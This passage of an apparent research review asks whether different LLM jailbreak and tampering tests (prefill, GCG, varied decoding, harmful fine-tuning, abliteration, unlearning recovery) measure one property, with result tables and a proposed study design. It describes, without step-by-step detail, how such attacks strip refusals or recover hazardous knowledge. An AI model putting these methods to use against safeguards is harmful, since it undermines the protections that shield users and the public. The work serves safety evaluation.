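Some measures, including StrongREJECT, score the quality of a model's answers as well as its willingness to give them, so even a perfect judge would not make all scores comparable. After fine-tuning attacks, instruction-trained Llama 3 models usually scored as more harmful than their base versions. Hossain and colleagues found that the two refused at similar rates, but the instruction-trained models wrote better answers to harmful requests. Including quality makes sense when estimating danger, but comparisons of how firmly models refuse should use only the refusal part of the score.

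Models also start with different scores. Before any attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base model 0.31. The base model was probably not safer, and Hossain and colleagues attribute its lower score to poor instruction-following. After the worst attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 and the base model between 0.86 and 0.90, the range for all the undefended models of this size. Comparing how much the scores rose can therefore suggest a different conclusion from comparing the final scores.

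| Summary | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute score after attack | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Increase over the starting score | 0.26 | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| Increase as a share of the room left below 1 | 72% | 80% to 86% |
| When the score first passes 0.5 | Before any attack | Only under attack |

The models are equally vulnerable when judged by their absolute scores. The base model looks twice as fragile when judged by the increase in score, but only because it started lower. With a threshold of 0.5, the instruction-trained model fails before any fine-tuning, so its fine-tuning budget is zero. The absolute score is the right measure for judging how much harm a released model could do, and the increase shows how much an attack changed a given model. A shared threshold is best for comparing depth between models, but only if they start well below it.

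Relative changes do have one advantage, which is that they are less sensitive to a judge that misses harmful answers. With their own defence and the safety reminder both in place, Li and colleagues recorded these attack success rates (%) for LLaDA on WildJailbreak:

| Judge | Before | After | Points lost | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.75 | 2.45 | 5.3 | 68% |
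| People | 22.50 | 6.00 | 16.5 | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.95 | 8.50 | 15.5 | 65% |

The percentage-point reductions differ by a factor of three, while the relative reductions are similar. If a judge misses the same share of harmful answers before and after a defence is applied, both measured rates shrink by the same proportion, so the relative reduction doesn't change. False alarms do change it. If a defence cut the true rate from 10% to 1%, the rate measured by the first judge in the worked example would fall from 13.5% to 5.9%, a reduction of 57% instead of 90%.

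The choice of requests also affects a model's score before any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, including some about dating apps, on which models gave "harmful" answers 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. They considered only one of ten requests about political activity a clear violation of OpenAI's policy and seven borderline. On requests like these, a model can get a worse score for being helpful.

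### The number of attempts

Even within a single comparison, the number of answers per request can differ. Huang's group reported that varying the decoding settings succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, while GCG, an established attack that adds an optimised string of text, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first attack used 392 answers per request and GCG used one.

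They then repeated the experiment on two Llama-2 chat models, drawing 49 answers at every setting. The rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings allowed more variety. The added variety spread the risk over more requests, so repeated attempts succeeded on more of them. Comparing two models by the best of 49 answers would therefore partly measure how varied their answers are.

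### The minimum for a fair comparison

Some of these differences can be removed by design, and the rest can at least be reported.

| Source of difference | Keep the same | Report for each model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer | Prefill text, cut at the same characters | Length in characters and in tokens |
| Divergence | Text scored | Base model, its refusal rate, nats per 100 characters |
| Prompt | System prompt, or none | Template and the exact text received |
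| Reasoning | Position of the prefill, parts of the output judged | Reasoning setting, answers cut off by the length limit |
| Sampling | Attempts per request | Decoding settings, rate for a single attempt |
| Weights | Numerical precision | Any compression |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions and cutoff | Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of human labels |
| Ability | Floor on a general test | Refusal rate apart from answer quality |
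| Starting point | Requests and harmfulness threshold | Harmfulness before the attack |

Human labels are the most expensive item and the one papers most often omit. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely assess a judge separately for each model. A few hundred labels per model are too few to resolve a difference of 2 or 3 points, but they should reveal errors as large as Llama Guard's on LLaDA. Testers should also keep every answer with its prompt and settings. Without those records, nobody can apply a better judge later or recalculate a best-of-49 score as a single-attempt rate.

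## Do the different tests measure one property?

Even when a test treats every model fairly, another test may rank the same models differently. If all the tests measured a single property, they would differ only in difficulty, sensitivity and noise. In the simplest version, the score of model i on test j is

score(i, j) = a(j) + b(j) × d(i) + error,

where a higher score is safer, d(i) is the model's alignment depth, a(j) reflects how easy the test is, and b(j) is how strongly the test responds to depth.

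If the tests measure one property, models should rank in the same order on every test, apart from error. Training that increases depth should also improve every score, in fixed proportions. For example, if one kind of training raises refusal recovery by 20 percentage points and the refusal rate after fine-tuning by 10, another kind that raises recovery by 40 should raise the refusal rate after fine-tuning by about 20, as long as neither score is close to 0% or 100%.

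A model can pass one test and fail another even if both measure the same property, because the failed test may be harder. The hypothesis that the tests measure one property becomes doubtful if models rank in a different order on different tests, or if training improves one score and leaves another unchanged.

Noise makes both predictions harder to check. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear on a repeat of the test, then

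observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

Two tests of the same property would correlate at only 0.59 if their reliabilities were 0.7 and 0.5. Using different harmfulness measures also lowers the correlation. The measures that Hossain and colleagues compared had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with StrongREJECT on the same attacked models. A correlation of 0.6 between a prefill test and a fine-tuning test that use different measures could therefore be about as high as we should expect, even if they measure the same property.

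### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The largest relevant comparison comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight checkpoints from each. Adding a released TAR model brought the total to 65 models.

Each model underwent 11 attacks. Five changed only the input: two used gradients to search for an adversarial string, two searched without gradients, and one was a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing the input embeddings, disturbing a hidden layer, deleting 15% of the weights, fine-tuning on harmless text, or adversarial fine-tuning, which was done in two ways (LoRA and full). An attack's score was the rise in the model's accuracy on the WMDP-bio test.

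Che and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, a method for summarizing a table of scores with fewer numbers. Suppose each model is a point on a graph, with its score under one attack on the horizontal axis and its score under another on the vertical axis. If the two scores rise and fall together, the points lie close to a line, and a model's position along that line nearly determines both scores. The line is the first principal component. Each later component is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. For two attacks with equally spread scores and a correlation of 0.8, the first component explains (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%, of the variation.

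For the 11 attacks, three components explained 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues conclude that robustness lies in a "low-dimensional" space and that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. Although the 89% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, the result is some evidence that the attacks don't measure 11 unrelated properties. It doesn't show that they all measure the same one.

One reason is that scores vary much more for some attacks than for others. Che and colleagues describe centring the scores but don't mention rescaling them so that each attack counts equally. Suppose the scores for two fine-tuning attacks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the scores for the other nine attacks have one of 4 points, and the scores for all 11 are uncorrelated. Three components would still explain 78% of the variation, because the two fine-tuning attacks account for most of it.

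The 65 models are also far from independent. They all come from one original model, and the eight checkpoints from each method are stages of a single training run. When an early checkpoint has unlearned very little, every attack has little to recover, so the attacks look related. Che and colleagues reduced this problem in the component analysis by giving more weight to models that had lost the hazardous knowledge and kept their general ability.

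### Which attacks go together

The five input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, so they rank these models in nearly the same order. Correlations involving tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied. The first component mainly separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. Fine-tuning on harmless text clustered instead with weight deletion and the input attacks that did not use gradients.

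The ranking of the best checkpoints from each method changes from test to test. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP-bio, where guessing scores 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
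| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Representation rerouting and RMU start at the same accuracy, but representation rerouting resists input attacks better (28% vs. 34%) and tampering worse (66% vs. 57%). Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the rise in accuracy under the best input attack and the rise under the best tampering attack is only about 0.3. This estimate is very uncertain because there are only eight methods, with one training run each, but it doesn't support using either kind of attack as a substitute for the other.

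TAR looks robust to both, but its general ability had collapsed, so its weight in the component analysis was close to zero. The analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about the one method that withstood most of the fine-tuning.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could reveal a model's vulnerability to input attacks unknown to the evaluator. For 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. It recovered at least as much as a private attack run by the UK AI Security Institute for 60 of the models.

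This makes fine-tuning a useful upper estimate of what input attacks can recover, but an upper estimate may not rank models correctly. If a fine-tuning attack took every model to 70%, it would exceed nearly every input attack but would not show which model resists input attacks best. The milder tampering attacks (disturbed embeddings, disturbed hidden layers, weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning) tracked the success of input attacks most closely. Of these, only weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning also correlated clearly with the institute's attack.

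Adding tampering results to input-attack results also improved a forecast of each model's worst case, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Adding them did not consistently improve forecasts of the average input attack, which other input attacks already predicted well. The results also did not carry over well to a different biology test from the institute. After Che and colleagues removed the part of those scores that WMDP-bio accuracy explained, most tampering attacks predicted little of the rest.

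The paper's best-known result is that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. According to the text, all fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The comparison by O'Brien and colleagues lists 16 steps for this study, which is therefore probably too few. The central claim still holds, because a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. According to the settings, those examples came from the non-hazardous biology set, so the methods had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

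### The nine refusal models

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge, and only a smaller experiment in the paper concerns refusal. In that experiment, Che and colleagues ran similar attacks on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, including models trained with representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and TAR. The ninth had been trained to comply with every request.

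Here three components explained 96% of the variation, and every attack contributed to the first component in the same direction, as we would expect if the attacks measured one property. But with only nine models, the scores can vary in at most eight dimensions after subtracting the average, however many attacks there are. Three components would explain 37.5% of the variation even if it were spread evenly over all eight, and usually considerably more if the scores were random. The uncensored model may also account for part of the shared direction, because it already complied without an attack and so no attack could raise its score much.

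Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the best input attack, and they say that nine models are too few for strong conclusions. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.87. The success of tampering did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, but that result comes from the same nine models.

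### Training a model to recover

Correlations between models can't show whether improving one kind of robustness improves another. Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples, in which a response opens harmfully and then turns back to a refusal. They built these examples from 256 harmful requests. To preserve the model's general behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with answers it had given before this training.

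Divergence from the base model rose at later positions in harmful answers, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell for every attack in the table. All figures in the table are percentages on HEx-PHI.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0 | 4.5 | 92 |
| Fine-tuning on conversation summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 91 |
| Varied decoding settings | 54.9 | 11.3 | 79 |
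| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 75 |
| GCG suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning into an obedient persona | 79.5 | 53.9 | 32 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a hidden trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 | 12 |

The higher divergence and the prefill result are weak evidence for a shared property, because the training targeted both directly. The results for GCG and decoding settings are stronger evidence, because the recovery examples contained neither. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, so a model that recovers from such an opening should resist both GCG and unlucky sampling.

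GCG may have kept half its success because its suffix stays in the prompt and can influence the whole answer. Because the search sometimes failed, the GCG figures average only the three most successful of ten runs, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

Harmful fine-tuning still worked on more than half the requests after recovery training, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that recovery and resistance to fine-tuning are separate properties. All three malicious fine-tuning attacks became less successful, and the relative reduction understates the change for attacks that start near 100%. Recovery training cut the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 6.5 for harmful fine-tuning and 2.5 for GCG. A single property could produce this pattern if fine-tuning tests it more severely. Qi and colleagues also measured ASR only after a fixed 25 passes through the data,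 so the table doesn't show how much recovery training changed the amount of fine-tuning needed to break the model's safety training.

The experiment had no control model trained on the same 256 requests and refusals without the harmful openings. If such a model had improved as much against GCG and fine-tuning, extra safety training of any kind would explain the gains. Without that comparison, the results show that the training improved many scores together, but not that it did so by reaching further into the answer.

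### Protecting the first five tokens

The other experiment by Qi and colleagues changed the attack instead of the model. They limited how far harmful fine-tuning could move the probabilities of the first five tokens. To check whether those positions mattered, they also varied how strong the limits were and which tokens they applied to. The last column shows how well the model learned school mathematics under the same limits.

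| Limits during fine-tuning | ASR after harmful fine-tuning (%) | Mathematics accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| Weak at every token | 86.2 | 39.4 |
| Medium at every token | 7.2 | 34.8 |
| Strong at every token | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Medium on token 1, strong on tokens 2 to 5, weak afterwards | 4.6 | 37.4 |

The version in the last row differs from weak limits everywhere only in its limits on the first five tokens, yet ASR falls from 86.2% to 4.6%, so the limits on those tokens account for nearly all the protection. This connects two of the measures of depth, because the attack takes effect at the positions where the divergence curve is highest.

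The ablations don't include the reverse arrangement, with strong limits only after token five. If that also stopped the attack, the attack would need to change the later tokens as well as the opening. The result also depends on a learning-rate warm-up. The limits have no effect at the first step, where the update is the same as in ordinary training, so Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate slowly over ten steps. Without this warm-up, the attack success rate was 29.1%. The warm-up alone gave no protection, with a success rate of 89.4%.

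This experiment explains how the attack works but does not test whether deeper safety training protects a model, because every run started from the same model. Adding the limits to the recovery-trained model gave an ASR of 5.2%, about the same as the 4.6% for the original model. Both are so low that any extra benefit from recovery training would be hard to see.

### Models hardened against fine-tuning

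Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They took models hardened against fine-tuning with TAR and SEAM and attacked them in other ways. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning also damages its general ability.

They used two attacks that need no further training. The first, a prefill, starts the model's reply with a fixed, generic agreement to help. The second, abliteration, edits the weights of one layer to remove the refusal direction. They tried abliteration on every layer at three strengths, which makes 96 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any version gave a harmful answer. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) for this model on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests.

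| Version | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

Abliteration clearly defeats SEAM. The 96 attempts account for part of its success, but a single configuration, chosen on separate requests, still succeeded 58% of the time. Prefilling had a modest effect on all three versions and a larger one on the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, where it raised ASR from 3% to 20%. The FAR.AI study found that a generic opening is a weak test, so we can infer little from these results about how the models would handle a better opening.

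*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". In the original sense of the term, a model with shallow alignment should continue a harmful answer once it has begun. The small effect of prefilling at 8 billion parameters doesn't show that. The abliteration results show that the models depend on a refusal direction, which is a different weakness.

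High attack success under abliteration doesn't show that the tests measure different properties either, because abliteration may just be a stronger attack. Both hardened models resisted both attacks better than the original did. Comparing the gains in resistance would settle the question, and a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes that possible. Kuo and colleagues added their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which removes the refusal direction during training and penalises the edited model for predicting harmful text. The table gives ASR (%) on BeaverTails for eight of the nine versions they tested.

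| Version | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

Abliteration and fine-tuning give similar rankings of the original model and the four existing defences, with a rank correlation of 0.8. SEAM failed under abliteration, but it also barely resisted fine-tuning in this experiment, so its failure isn't evidence of two separate properties. Including the three versions with ART reduces the correlation to about 0.1. ART lowers the attack success rate by 34 points under abliteration but doesn't change it under fine-tuning, while TAR lowers it by 16 points under abliteration and 26 under fine-tuning. If both tests measured one property in fixed proportions, TAR's results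 would imply that ART lowers the fine-tuning success rate by more than 50 points.

A good objection to this argument is that ART trains against the same attack that the test uses, so it could raise the test score without changing the underlying property, much as rehearsing exam questions can raise a student's mark without improving their grasp of the subject. Training for one test can show that a model's score on that test can be raised separately from its other scores, but it can't show that the scores of ordinary models, which weren't trained for the test, reflect separate properties.

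Some reported scores also vary too much for comparisons of gains to be reliable. TAR's ASR under abliteration on BeaverTails is 26% in one experiment and 83% in the other, with the same original model, though differences in training might explain this gap. On HarmBench, two results for what should be the same 96-version search are 33% and 77%.

ART did help against another attack on a smaller model, Gemma3-1B-IT, where it reduced ASR from 93% to 49% under abliteration and from 20% to 5% under prefilling. This hints that internal tests and prefill tests have something in common. However, refusals of harmless requests also rose from none to 11%, so some of the improvement probably came from the model refusing more of everything.

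A second 2026 study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct (which had safety training built into its pretraining), and a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and another removed the refusal direction. Harmful answers increased substantially, and the paper describes safeguards against harmful fine-tuning as brittle under these attacks, which require fewer resources than fine-tuning. This extends the finding to newer models. But the three models differ in family, size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any safeguard.

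Conversely, hardening a model against changes to its internal activations does not seem to help it resist fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct models that developers had hardened this way with representation rerouting, latent adversarial training or ReFAT, which simulates removing the refusal direction. After malicious fine-tuning, these models refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, attacks this strong could hide a benefit that would show up with less fine-tuning.

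### One property, a few or many?

The strongest evidence that the tests measure one property is that the input attacks ranked Che and colleagues' models almost identically, and that recovery training improved every score in the table. But these results could have a common cause other than depth. A model will do better on most tests if it refuses more requests of every kind, or if it has become too incompetent to give a harmful answer.

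If the tests measured entirely separate properties, that would explain why representation rerouting and RMU swap ranks between tests, and why ART does not affect resistance to fine-tuning. It would also fit the finding that a model can recognise harm without refusing. But it would not obviously explain why results on different input attacks are highly correlated, or why recovery training also improves resistance to GCG and decoding attacks.

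The evidence fits a few related properties better than a single one. Resistance to input attacks and resistance to harmless fine-tuning seem to belong together, while resistance to adversarial fine-tuning seems at least partly separate. Che and colleagues found this grouping in their correlations. One TamperBench result is consistent with it, since the CRL defence helped after harmless fine-tuning but not after malicious fine-tuning. It is unclear where internal tests belong. In Che and colleagues' results, disturbing a hidden layer behaved much like an input attack. Abliteration results, however, tracked fine-tuning results across the existing defences and diverged from them under ART.

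The grouping is tentative even for input attacks. Models trained with OPSA, the self-distillation method of Fu and colleagues, resisted harmful openings better than models trained with ThinkSafe, but they resisted an adaptive attacker less well. Nearly all the evidence on fine-tuning comes from Llama models, and the clearest correlations are for the unlearning of biology knowledge rather than for refusal.

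### A study that could decide

A better study would start with ordinary released models from many families, before any training for a particular test. With 40 independent models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.70. Models from one family share data and training methods, so the interval for 40 models from 15 families would be wider. The analysis should also leave out one family at a time and check that the pattern remains.

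A study to answer this question would measure each supposed property in at least two ways. It could test recovery with prefills from another model and with openings resampled from the model itself, resistance to fine-tuning with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and internal dependence by removing the refusal direction and by adding graded noise. Psychologists call this a multitrait–multimethod design. The invented correlations below show what each hypothesis would predict after correction for measurement noise.

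| Pair of tests | One property | A few related properties | Separate properties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign and resampled openings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Full fine-tuning and LoRA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prefill and decoding settings | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Prefill and harmful fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first two rows check the tests themselves. If two ways of measuring recovery disagree, we can't use a weak correlation between recovery and fine-tuning to judge whether the properties are separate. Repeated runs with different seeds would provide the reliabilities needed for the correction. The study should also use more than one judge, because the same judge's mistakes could make unrelated tests look related.

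The fine-tuning tests would need small, fixed budgets, such as 16 and 64 steps. Trying 40 settings for each of the two kinds of fine-tuning on 40 models would take 3,200 training runs per budget, about half as many as TamperBench's main search. Each model would also take a test of general ability and answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers could then check whether the correlations remain among models that are equally capable and equally prone to refusing harmless requests.

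The second half of the study would train several of these models on recovery examples, on the same requests with plain refusals, against simulated fine-tuning, or against removal of the refusal direction. It would then run every test on every trained model, including attacks that none of the training had used. If recovery examples improved resistance to fine-tuning more than plain refusals did, in several model families and without increasing refusals of harmless requests, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. If each kind of training improved results only on its own test, the case for separate properties would be much stronger than it is now.
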